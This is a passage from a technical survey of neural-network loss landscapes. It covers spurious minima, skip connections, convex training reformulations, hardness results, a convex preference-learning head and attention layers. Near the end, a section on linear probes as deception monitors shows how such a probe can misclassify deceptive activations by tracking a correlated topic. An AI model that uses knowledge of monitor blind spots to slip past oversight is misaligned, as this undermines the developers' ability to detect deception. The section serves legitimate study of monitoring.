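If ε is small enough, the bracket is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around w than at w itself, so the ball inside the sphere contains a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that this minimum is not global. The result extends to almost all teachers with random weights in high dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

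Gradient descent can easily reach these minima. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, with 1,000 runs for each size, it ended at a spurious minimum in 0.3% of runs when the student and teacher had 6 units each, 35% when they had 10 and 94% when they had 20. Adding one spare student unit made this much rarer with small teachers but helped less with large ones. With 19 teacher units and 20 student units, 49% of runs still ended at a spurious minimum. With two or more spare units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima up to a student width of 20.

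### How a wrong unit stays in place

The smallest of these minima occurs in a network with six units, and Safran and Shamir list the weights. Each teacher unit depends on one coordinate of the input. Five student units have nearly the right weights, with 0.99 on their own coordinate, but each also has 0.31 on the first coordinate. The sixth unit should depend only on the first coordinate, but its weight there has the wrong sign, at −0.60, and it has a weight of 0.22 on each of the others.

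Since max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|, the network splits into a linear part, whose weight vector is half the sum of all the units' weight vectors, and a part made of absolute values. On the first coordinate, the student's weights add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, and the teacher's add up to 1, so the five good units almost exactly offset the reversed unit's linear error. If the reversed unit alone turned to face the right way, the first coordinate would be counted about two and a half times, and the loss would jump from 0.025 to more than 0.3.

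The trapped network's mean squared error is only 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output, but the network is far off on particular inputs. When the first coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0, it returns 1.54 where the teacher returns 1. When the first coordinate is -1 instead, it returns 0.60 where the teacher returns 0.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima systematically. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products among student units and between student and teacher units, so gradient flow becomes a closed set of equations in these inner products, whatever the input dimension. Huang and colleagues assume that the student units fall into two groups, those aligned with their teacher unit and those reversed, and that all units within a group are interchangeable.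 This leaves 11 equations for 11 unknowns when the student is as wide as the teacher. Each number of reversed units gives a family of minima with its own loss. As more units are reversed, the others have to compensate more, and eventually the arrangement becomes unstable.

The predicted loss levels were tested by running gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher. The final losses clustered tightly at discrete levels that matched the predictions.

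| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The other runs ended elsewhere, some with five or six reversed units. The 99.6% figure is uncertain because the paper's own comparison of optimizers reports 77.5% for plain gradient descent in the same setting. The two-group pattern is also an assumption based on observed minima, so the list of families may be incomplete.

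Training on fresh examples with small steps follows the same equations, so using each example only once would not avoid these traps. Forcing the student's weight vectors to stay orthonormal would rule the traps out, because the aligned units could no longer adjust to compensate, but runs with this constraint had not converged after 12 million steps.

Adding one spare unit eliminates the family of minima with a single reversed unit but leaves the families with two or more. The remaining minima are more than minima of the smaller network with an idle unit attached. In Safran and Shamir's smallest example with a spare unit, which has eight teacher units and nine student units, two student units point away from the same teacher vector.

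Arjevani and Field (2022) used the problem's symmetry to prove results of this kind in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. One extra unit turns the most symmetric family of spurious minima into saddles. A less symmetric family, with the pattern of the six-unit example, exists when there are at least six teacher units. With one extra unit, it still exists when there are at least eight teacher units, and with two extra units it disappears. The new descent directions can have little curvature. For the most symmetric family, their curvature tends to about −0.0075 as the problem grows, while the largest curvatures grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

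### What extra width can guarantee

Two spare units were enough to avoid bad local minima in small experiments, but a guarantee requires a theorem. Most known theorems concern networks far wider than their task requires, and each has limitations.

The simplest argument against bad local minima depends on the network's width. Let Φ be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs, with one row per training example and one column per unit. If a is the vector of output weights and y the vector of targets, the errors are r = Φa − y. At a critical point of the squared error, the derivative with respect to a is zero, so Φᵀr = 0. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as examples, then r = 0. A critical point with positive loss can therefore exist only where the rows are linearly dependent, for instance because many units output zero on every example.

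Bad local minima exist in nonlinear networks, so theorists settled for a weaker property. A landscape has no bad valleys if every parameter setting has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier proofs that two-layer ReLU networks with more units than examples have this property. Such landscapes can still have flat regions where gradient descent gets stuck. For example, the model v·max(0, ux) has no bad valleys, because from any negative u there is a path that shrinks v to zero, moves u to the positive side at a constant loss of ¼, and then increases v. Gradient descent gets stuck after the first step because the loss is then flat in u.

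In the neural tangent kernel regime, the network is very wide and starts with large weights. Its hidden weights barely change during training, so training resembles linear regression on fixed random features, which is a convex problem. Under suitable assumptions, gradient descent then fits the training data perfectly, but the hidden units learn almost nothing about the task.

In the mean-field limit, the number of units goes to infinity while each one's contribution shrinks, so a distribution over weight vectors describes the network. The output is linear in this distribution, so the squared error is convex in it, and several groups proved in 2018 that training finds a global optimum under assumptions about the activation and the starting distribution. Huang and colleagues object that these results give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof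 that even an infinitely wide ReLU network can end at a spurious minimum if its initial weights are small enough.

### Weight decay again

All these results are for the loss without weight decay. To study the effect of weight decay, Boursier and colleagues divided the parameter space into regions according to which units are active on which training examples. Earlier work had shown that, with n examples and d inputs, a width of about n/d is enough for most regions to contain no spurious minimum of the loss without weight decay. With weight decay, the width has to be on the order of min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, for almost every region to contain a global minimum and no spurious one. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs each, ignoring constants, the width is 100 units without weight decay and 10³⁰ with it.

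Many networks fit the data, but few do so with the smallest weights. A network with the smallest weights needs certain units that are active on exactly the right examples, and random initialization has to supply them. The proof treats this as a coupon-collector problem, where each unit draws one of up to min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) possible activation patterns.

Without this requirement, gradient flow can fail to reach a global minimum. If the inputs are mutually perpendicular, units keep their activation patterns throughout training. Boursier and colleagues show that, for a small enough penalty, gradient flow then reaches a global minimum with probability at most m·2^(−n*), where m is the width and n* is the larger of the numbers of positive and negative labels. With 100 examples, none labeled zero, n* is at least 50, so a network with a million units has less than one chance in a billion of reaching a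 global minimum.

These failures are milder than the reversed units because the trained network may still fit the data almost perfectly. In one of their constructions, training from small weights produces a network equivalent to a single ReLU. This network fits the data almost exactly, but at any width above one it is not a global minimum of the penalized loss. It is usually a saddle, which the saddle-avoidance theorem does not rule out because the theorem requires a smooth loss. A single ReLU may well be a better model than the optimum, but a guarantee based on the properties of the global minimum would then describe a network that training does not produce.

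### A trap that survives at every width

In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026), Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues constructed a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width from three upward. Extra width therefore does not always remove every spurious minimum in the teacher-student problem, although the success of one or two spare units had suggested that a modest amount might.

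The teacher's weight vectors have length one and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. At the false minimum, a three-unit student has vectors at about 320°, 190° and 65°, with lengths of 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60. The proof, like Safran and Shamir's, starts from a numerical candidate. It then shows that the loss curves upward throughout a small box around the candidate and that the gradient at the center is tiny, so the box contains exactly one minimum. The loss at that minimum is positive because the teacher's output has a kink along a line where the student's is smooth.

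The construction extends to wider students by splitting the third unit into any number of copies with the same direction and with lengths that add up to its own. This leaves the network's function unchanged. Spreading the copies apart can only raise the loss, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's length, viewed as a function of direction, curves upward at 65°. By contrast, splitting a unit at many of the orthonormal teacher's minima creates a direction in which the loss decreases.

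For ReLU networks with two inputs and positive output weights, any critical point provably has at most twice as many distinct unit directions as the teacher has units. If the teacher has three units, even a student with a million units would have at most six distinct directions at any critical point.

This spurious minimum has a low loss, about 0.004 when calculated from the published weights, so the mean squared error is less than 2% of the variance of the teacher's output. The theorem does not determine how often training ends there. It is also consistent with the mean-field results, which assume a starting distribution with units in all directions, whereas the spurious minimum uses only three. But it does mean that no theorem can rule out spurious minima for this architecture based on width alone.

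### What a linear skip changes

The same paper proves that a small change to the architecture removes the trap. The change is a learned linear skip, a trainable linear map b·x that runs directly from the input to the output alongside the hidden layer. The formula max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z| explains why it helps. The skip can absorb the linear halves of all the units, and the loss becomes

½E[(½Σ sᵢ|wᵢ·x| − ½Σ tₖ|vₖ·x|)²] + ½‖b − b*‖².

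Here wᵢ and vₖ are the directions of the student's and teacher's units, sᵢ and tₖ are their strengths (output weight times length), and b* is the best skip for the current hidden units. An absolute value is the same for w and −w, so a reversed unit no longer causes an error that the other units have to compensate for.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs without bias terms, a single output and a trainable linear skip.
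- A teacher of the same form generates the labels without noise. It may have any linear skip, but its output weights are positive and its hidden weight vectors lie in one plane. The input can have any number of dimensions.
- The student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher.
- The loss is the mean squared error over the whole distribution of standard Gaussian inputs.
- At the minimum in question, none of the student's output weights is negative and none of its hidden weight vectors is zero.

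Every local minimum that meets these conditions has zero loss. Since the Gaussian distribution covers the whole input space, the student computes the teacher's function exactly on every input. The landscape is "benign" in a weaker sense than usual, because the theorem does not show that the other critical points are strict saddles. The theorem also leaves open whether spurious minima exist when some output weights are negative.

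In outline, the proof assumes that a local minimum has positive loss and derives a contradiction. Such a minimum cannot contain a unit of zero strength, because adjusting that unit would lower the loss. All the student's units must lie in the teacher's plane, where each unit defines a line through the origin. No two student units can share a line, because moving them apart would lower the loss (the opposite of what happens in the counterexample). A teacher line must lie between any two neighboring student lines, so the teacher has at least as many units as the student. This is a contradiction if the student is wider. If the widths are equal, the lines alternate exactly, and one can construct a direction in which the loss curves downward, which is impossible at a local minimum.

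The step that confines the student to the teacher's plane is itself a theorem, and it may be the more interesting of the two for a safety argument. If no student output weight is negative, every active student unit at a local minimum lies in the subspace spanned by the teacher vectors, whatever that subspace is and with or without a skip connection. At any such minimum, spurious or global, the student's output therefore does not depend on input directions that have no effect on the teacher's output.

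Earlier theorems about networks with skip connections were weaker. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, these theorems compare a local minimum only with the best linear predictor, which may model a nonlinear target poorly.

The result extends only partly to finite data. For any fixed radius r, if the training inputs approximate the Gaussian distribution closely enough, every point that has the lowest loss within distance r of itself has zero training loss. Local minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance may still have nonzero loss. The proof is by contradiction and gives no usable formula for how much data is enough, so an engineer could not apply the result to a particular data set.

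Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds even when the teacher's vectors do not lie in a plane. If so, it would also cover the orthonormal teachers of Safran and Shamir, whose vectors span six or more dimensions.

### Removing bad minima by adding a parameter

There is a far more general way to eliminate bad minima, though it shows that a landscape theorem can be worth less than it seems. In 2018 Shiyu Liang and others proved that adding one special neuron to a network removes all bad local minima for suitable classification losses on finite data. The neuron computes c·exp(w·x + b) from its input x, and a penalty discourages large values of c.

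The first half of the argument shows that the added neuron is switched off at any critical point. If G is the derivative of the data loss with respect to c, then the derivative with respect to b is cG. At a critical point, cG = 0 and G + λc = 0, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the second equation by c gives λc² = 0, so c = 0, leaving only the original network. The rest of the proof shows that, at a local minimum, this network must be globally optimal.

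The objection is that descent may never arrive at such a minimum. A cruder version of the trick makes the problem obvious. Take any loss L(θ) whose lowest value is zero, add one parameter b, and train on

L(θ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ).

The derivative with respect to b is −L(θ)e⁻ᵇ, which is zero only if L(θ) is zero. The new loss therefore has no critical points except the global minima of L, whatever L looks like. But if θ starts at a bad minimum of L, it stays there while descent increases b forever. The loss decreases toward the same bad value as before, so the false minimum has moved to infinity. The exponential neuron can diverge in a similar way, since c can shrink toward zero while b grows, keeping c·eᵇ fixed with almost no penalty.

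So the first claim of a guarantee, that a theorem characterizes every minimum, can be true almost trivially while the third claim, that training ends near one of them, fails. Such a theorem is useful only with a proof that the parameters stay bounded. The linear skip has such a proof. The best skip b* is finite for any hidden units, and as long as the output weights are not negative, the units cannot cancel each other, so a bounded loss keeps all the strengths bounded.

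### Proofs found by AI

AI did much of the work on the skip theorem and the counterexample. Between July and September 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents to suggest conjectures, search for proofs and counterexamples, and write the formal versions. They estimate that this used about 40 weekly allowances of one high-tier subscription and 20 of another. At first, AI judges checked the arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, but they missed hallucinations. The researchers then required a complete proof in Lean, the proof assistant that Furman and colleagues also used for their tree networks. Humans chose the questions, decided which branches to pursue and checked that the formal statements had the intended meaning.

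One part of the result has no readable proof. When teacher and student have equal widths, the last step depends on a long trigonometric inequality that the AI search produced. Repeated attempts to turn it into a conventional argument failed, so the paper prints the inequality and gives its derivation only in Lean. A safety argument can still use the theorem if its users trust the checker and understand the statement, and the paper prints its five main statements in Lean so that readers can compare them with the prose. However, the opaque proof makes it harder to judge which assumptions could be relaxed.

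Theorems of this kind will probably become much easier to produce, and so will counterexamples, which are just as valuable to anyone who might otherwise rely on a false conjecture. Finding statements that are both provable and relevant to systems people train may be harder. The skip theorem depends on an exact formula for the average product of two ReLU outputs under Gaussian inputs. That formula has no counterpart for networks with more than one hidden layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether a skip would also remove bad minima in those networks.

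## Rewriting training as a convex problem

The shape of a loss depends partly on the choice of variables. For example, ½(uv − 1)² is not convex in u and v, but it is convex in the product uv. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found a change of variables that makes the training problem convex for two-layer ReLU networks. A convex loss has no saddles or false minima, so the first claim of a guarantee, that a theorem characterizes every minimum, holds immediately. However, the new problem can have an enormous number of variables.

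### From units to patterns

Let X be the matrix of training inputs, one per row, and y the list of n targets. A network with input weights uⱼ and output weights aⱼ has the training loss

½‖Σ max(0, Xuⱼ)aⱼ − y‖² + (λ/2) Σ (‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The reformulation has four steps.

1. Fix the training inputs. Each hidden unit is then on for some examples and off for the others.
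2. List every on-off pattern that some weight vector can produce. Write pattern i as a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a 1 for each example where the unit is on and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Give each pattern its own linear model. The weight vectors v that produce pattern i form a cone, and inside it max(0, Xv) equals DᵢXv, which is linear in v.
4. Replace weight decay with a penalty on the length of each pattern's vector. Rescaling a unit's two layers in opposite directions leaves its output unchanged, and the penalty ½(‖u‖² + a²) is smallest when ‖u‖ = |a|. It then equals the length of v = |a|u.

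The result is the convex problem

minimize ½‖Σ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + λ Σ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

where vᵢ and wᵢ must lie in cone i. The vᵢ stand for units with positive output weights and the wᵢ for units with negative ones. Statisticians call this a group lasso penalty, and it tends to set whole vectors to zero, so the solution uses few patterns.

One vᵢ and one wᵢ per pattern are enough, because two units with the same pattern and output sign can be merged without raising the loss. The sum of their vectors lies in the same cone, gives the same combined output on the training data, and has a norm no greater than the sum of their norms. The recovered network has one unit for each nonzero vᵢ, with input weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖, and one for each nonzero wᵢ, with input weights wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and output weight −√‖wᵢ‖.

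Pilanci and Ergen prove that the lowest value of the convex problem equals the lowest loss of the original network if the network has at least m* hidden units, where m* is the number of nonzero vectors in a solution to the convex problem. Some solution always has at most n + 1 nonzero vectors. A narrower network may be unable to reach the optimum. Unlike the neural tangent kernel results, this theorem doesn't require the hidden weights to stay close to their starting values.

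The reformulation removes the trap in the one-unit model a·max(0, ux). Take two training examples, input 1 with target 1 and input −1 with target 0. A unit with positive u is on for the first example only, and a unit with negative u for the second only. If p and q are the network's outputs on the two examples, the convex problem reduces to

½(p − 1)² + ½q² + λ(|p| + |q|).

For λ below 1, the convex problem's only minimum is p = 1 − λ, q = 0. In the original weights, gradient descent with small steps from any negative u shrinks both weights toward zero and ends with a network that always outputs zero. That network corresponds to p = q = 0 in the new variables, where increasing p lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − λ. This direction is available because the convex problem has a variable for each pattern from the start, while a unit in the original network has to cross zero to change its pattern.

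Convexity also provides a test for networks that someone trained in the ordinary way. Take any list r of n numbers for which r·max(0, Xu) stays between −λ and λ for every vector u of length one. Then no network of any width has a loss below

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − r‖².

In the example with λ = 0.1, r = (0.1, 0) gives a bound of 0.095, which the optimal network attains. The network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, so the bound does not rule out a better one. This is the same kind of certificate as the one for robot maps, but confirming that r is valid requires checking every pattern.

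Even a certified optimum need not determine the function the network computes. With λ = 0.1 and two training inputs of length one, 120 degrees apart and both with target 1, one optimal network has a single unit pointing halfway between the inputs. Another has two units, one along each input. Both return 0.9 on the training inputs and have a loss of 0.19, but on an input of length one halfway between them, the first returns 1.8 and the second 0.9. They tie only at exactly 120 degrees. At 119 degrees only the first kind is optimal, and at 121 degrees only the second, so a tiny change in the data can double the output on an unseen input.

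### Counting the patterns

Each training example divides the space of weight vectors in two with a flat boundary through the origin, and the patterns are the regions between these boundaries. If the inputs have rank r, meaning that they span r dimensions, the number of patterns is at most

P = 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Inputs in general position attain this bound. It grows roughly like r(n/r)^r, which for 1,000 examples of rank 10 is 10²¹.

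| Rank of 1,000 inputs | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 1 million |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Pilanci and Ergen bound the solving time by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where d is the number of network inputs, n is the number of training examples, and r is the rank of the data matrix. For a fixed rank, the bound is polynomial in n, but for 1,000 examples with d = r = 10 it is about 10⁶⁶ steps.

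Convolutional networks have smaller ranks because each unit takes only a small patch of the image as input. A 3 × 3 filter has nine inputs, so the rank is at most nine whatever the image size. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the method to convolutional networks with two and three layers. With three layers, the variables cover combinations of first-layer and second-layer patterns, so the numbers of patterns multiply.

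### What sampling preserves

The usual remedy is to draw random weight vectors, record their patterns and solve the problem using only those patterns. The smaller problem is still convex, and each of its solutions still corresponds to a real network with the same loss, so its optimum can be higher than the true optimum but never lower. The two are equal if some optimal network uses only patterns in the sample. There is always an optimal network that uses at most n + 1 patterns.

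*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) cites proofs that sampling the patterns leaves the optimum unchanged under mild conditions, and that any difference is otherwise negligible. The worst case is less encouraging, since Boursier and colleagues require huge widths with weight decay for a similar reason: the needed patterns have to be drawn by chance. Unless someone has checked the conditions for a particular data set, a sampled solution is guaranteed to be the best only among networks that use the sampled patterns, though it may also be the best overall.

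Pilanci and Ergen's experiments were small. With five points on a line, which allow only ten patterns, stochastic gradient descent got stuck in runs with 8 hidden units and succeeded more often with 15 and 50. With 50 points in the plane, most gradient descent runs ended slightly above the optimum, and a convex problem with 50 sampled patterns could do better.

The change of variables doesn't alter the original landscape, but it has helped theorists study that landscape. Boursier and colleagues cite proofs, based on the convex problem, that a wide enough network has no bad valleys even with weight decay, though these proofs give no explicit width.

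### How hard exact training is

Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network of a given width can fit a data set exactly is NP-hard, even when the inputs have only two dimensions. No algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

This hardness result is compatible with the convex reformulation, which takes polynomial time in two dimensions, because the two solve different problems. The convex problem lets the network have up to n + 1 units and adds a penalty, while the NP-hard problem fixes a smaller width in advance. A network with at least n units can fit any consistent data, so deciding whether an exact fit exists is hard only for narrow networks. Unless P = NP, no landscape theorem can guarantee fast exact training of narrow networks on every data set. The hardness result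 doesn't rule out fast training on the data sets that people use.

Pilanci and Ergen argue that the exponential dependence on dimension is also unavoidable unless P = NP, citing *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018). The hardness result in that paper is for a network with two hidden units, so it does not by itself prove the claim for the wide, penalized networks covered by Pilanci and Ergen's theorem.

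Even a single ReLU is hard to fit when no perfect fit exists. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021) showed this in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* with a reduction from a clique problem, which is to find k vertices of a graph, one of each of k colors, with an edge between every pair. Each color gets its own two input dimensions, and each vertex becomes a point with target 1 on a circle in that plane. Many points with target 0 are placed halfway between any two vertices that cannot belong to the same clique. If a linear function with an offset is close to 1 at two points, it is also close to 1 halfway between them, so a ReLU that fits two incompatible vertices has a large error at the points between them. The lowest possible error therefore determines whether the clique exists.

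The reduction makes the problem W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. Under the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can solve it in time f(d)·nᶜ, where c does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues also proved the stronger result that no algorithm runs in time f(d)·n^o(d), where the exponent o(d) grows more slowly than d. Brute-force search over roughly nᵈ cases would then be essentially optimal.

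The stronger statement assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The refutation removes the support for hardness results about training that depend on ETH, but doesn't affect those that don't.

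| Result about exact training | Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard with two input dimensions | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| W[1]-hard in d, for one ReLU or for four with zero error | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| No f(d)·n^o(d) algorithm in the same two cases | ETH | lost its support |
| No 2^o(n) algorithm for n examples | ETH | lost its support |
| Time bounds for approximate training with two or more ReLUs | Gap-ETH, which implies ETH | lost their support |

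Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a bound that has lost its support may still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses Stefan Szeider's proposed replacement, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which states that finding a clique with one vertex from each row of a k × k grid takes about 2^(k log k) time. This hypothesis again rules out f(k)·n^o(k) algorithms for the clique problem. The ReLU reduction uses d = 2k dimensions, so the n^o(d) bound follows as well. FPT ≠ W[1] alone would not be enough, since it permits running times such as n^√d.

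In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute. Under this hypothesis, many lower bounds that ruled out 2^o(n) time still hold in a slightly weaker form, which rules out 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for every constant ε > 0.

The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone training a network. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

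### A convex head for language models

Feng and Pilanci used the convex reformulation to train language models on preference data, in which each prompt has two responses, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, adjusts the language model's weights to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the others. Its loss is not convex in those weights and can have degenerate optima. Their method, COALA, instead freezes the language model and trains a small network, called a head, on its internal features.

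In the first phase, COALA runs the training text through the frozen model and records the last layer's activations, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. It then solves the convex problem with sampled patterns to train a two-layer ReLU network that uses these activations to tell preferred from rejected responses. The solver, CRONOS, keeps separate copies of the variables for the squared error and for the penalty and cone constraints. It updates the copies in turn and pushes them toward agreement.

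The second phase freezes the head's first layer Θ as well and retrains only its output weights θ. For a training example with features f and label y = ±1, the loss is

log(1 + exp(γ − βy θ·h)), with h = max(0, Θf),

where β and γ are fixed numbers that set a scale and a margin. The head turns its score θ·h into a probability p with the logistic function, so log(p/(1 − p)) is the score itself. With the language model and Θ both frozen, h is a constant list of numbers for each example. The score is therefore linear in θ, which makes this an ordinary logistic regression with a margin, and the loss is convex.

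Feng and Pilanci prove a convergence rate for each phase. After K steps, the average of CRONOS's iterates has an excess loss on the order of 1/K and violates the constraints by a similar amount. In the second phase, accelerated gradient descent has an excess loss on the order of 1/k² after k steps. However, COALA's published algorithm uses AdamW in this phase, and the theorem doesn't cover AdamW. Even if each phase reaches its optimum, the finished head may not minimize the preference loss over both of its layers, because the second phase doesn't update Θ.

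#### Results against DPO

The experiments used six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters and four data sets: EduFeedback (synthetic tutoring conversations), UltraFeedback, IMDb film reviews and HelpSteer. For the three models in the main comparison, the table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval2, the percentages of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's. COALA's rate is listed first and DPO's second.

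| Model | EduFeedback | IMDb | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 / 24.2 | 24.9 / 24.3 | 20.8 / 17.7 |
| Dolphin-7B | 40.8 / 34.7 | 39.7 / 33.9 | 31.6 / 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 / 40.7 | 27.6 / 21.8 | 20.6 / 18.9 |

COALA is ahead in every cell, although two of its leads with Mistral are smaller than the variation between runs. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. On MT-Bench, Mistral scored 6.9 with COALA on EduFeedback and 6.1 with DPO, but 8.1 with plain supervised fine-tuning.

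Feng and Pilanci also asked 107 people to choose among answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. COALA won 39.1% of choices on educational questions and 42.7% on film reviews, compared with 28.8% and 24.8% for DPO. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlap on the educational questions and are narrowly separated on the reviews. These intervals don't account for variation between questions, which was large. COALA won 65% of the votes on "What is a sonata?" and 31% on a question about the most valuable work of art.

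COALA's clearest advantage is that it takes less computation to train. On EduFeedback, it used between 17% and 35% as much computation as DPO, depending on the model, and it ran on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. This comparison covers only training, and the head also adds some computation whenever the model generates text.

### What the convex guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the head. For the training problems in the two phases, every local minimum is global, the result holds for the finite training set, and the solvers in the theorems converge at known rates. The first three of the five claims are therefore much better supported for the head than for any full language model.

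A globally optimal head can still classify poorly. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the first-phase classifier that CRONOS trained was right only 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On IMDb it was right 90.4% of the time. Optimizing the head cannot compensate for frozen features that do not separate good responses from bad ones.

Feng and Pilanci expect COALA to perform worse than full fine-tuning when the features lack the information needed to tell responses apart, as with subtle differences in creative writing, or when a task requires the model to generate text in a fundamentally different way. They consider the trade-off worthwhile for short, factual, helpful answers.

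The guarantee also doesn't cover the labels. In EduFeedback, the preferred response is the tutor's immediate reply to a question, and the rejected response is the tutor's next reply, which answers a later question. In one published example, the question is about Baroque and Romantic music, and the rejected reply is about conductors. A head can reach the global optimum on such data by learning to recognize whether a reply answers the question, which is only a small part of what people want from a tutor.

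Text generation is even further from the theorem, and no theorem in the paper limits what the language model and head can write together. The frozen language model proposes likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Every five tokens, the head scores the text with each candidate added, and COALA uses these scores to adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. The head was trained on complete responses, but here it scores unfinished ones. COALA also rescales the scores so that the best candidate always gets the highest value and the worst the lowest, even when every candidate is bad.

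### Linear probes as monitors

The simplest convex head is a linear probe, a classifier that reads a frozen model's activations. Developers can use one as a monitor, for instance to flag signs of deception while the model runs. A typical training loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yₖ w·hₖ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where hₖ is the activation vector for example k and yₖ = ±1 is its label. The penalty makes the loss curve upward by at least λ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, w*. The second phase of COALA has nearly the same form but no penalty in its stated objective, so it has no minimum if the training data are separable.

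For the probe, an auditor can check the third claim with one gradient, because

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ.

Suppose all activations have length one and λ = 0.01. A gradient norm of 0.00001 then guarantees that the probe's score is within 0.001 of the optimal probe's score on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. By the same reasoning, replacing one of 10,000 training examples, even with a mislabeled one, moves w* by at most 2/(λn) = 0.02, so no score changes by more than 0.02. Guarantees this strong are not available for the network that the probe monitors.

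These guarantees cover only how close the probe is to the optimal one, and the optimal probe may track the wrong thing. Suppose activations have two components, the first for deception and the second for a topic that always accompanies it in the training data. Deceptive examples have activations (1, 2) and honest ones (−1, −2). The penalty then makes w* proportional to (1, 2), so the topic gets twice the weight of deception. A deceptive example on a different topic, with activations (1, −2), gets a score proportional to 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as honest. Retraining the probe on the same data would give the same result, since the minimum is unique. To fix this, the developer would need examples in which only deception or only the topic is present. Further training of the monitored model changes the activations, so the developer would also have to refit the probe and check it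 again.

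## Attention layers and transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns each token of its input into a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. An attention layer updates each vector using the others. For a query vector z and prompt vectors z₁, …, zₙ, it computes a score zᵢᵀUz for each i, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The results are the weights in an average of the vectors Vzᵢ. Training adjusts the matrices U and V. Real transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and alternate attention layers with small feedforward networks. Theorists often study linear attention, which skips the softmax and uses the scores divided by n as weights.

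### Linear regression inside a prompt

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple case. Each prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and a query x whose label the model must predict. The vector w is drawn at random for each prompt. The loss is the mean squared error over all possible prompts.

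With one-dimensional inputs, the landscape is a familiar one. Let p and q be the two entries of V and U that matter here, and set the rest to zero. A layer of linear attention then predicts pq·x·(1/n)Σxᵢyᵢ. If the inputs and w are standard Gaussian, the loss works out to

(1 + 2/n)(pq − n/(n + 2))² + 2/(n + 2).

Apart from the constants, this is the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)², so the landscape is benign. For 20 examples, pq is 0.91 at every minimum, and the remaining error is 9% of the target's variance. The labels contain no noise, so a single example is enough to compute w exactly as y₁/x₁. The layer can't do this division, so its global minimum is only the best that one layer of linear attention can do.

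In higher dimensions, Ahn and colleagues prove that a global minimum performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent on the regression problem in the prompt, starting from w = 0. "Preconditioned" means that each direction gets its own step size. Where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the step size is

1 / [(1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (1/n)Σλₖ].

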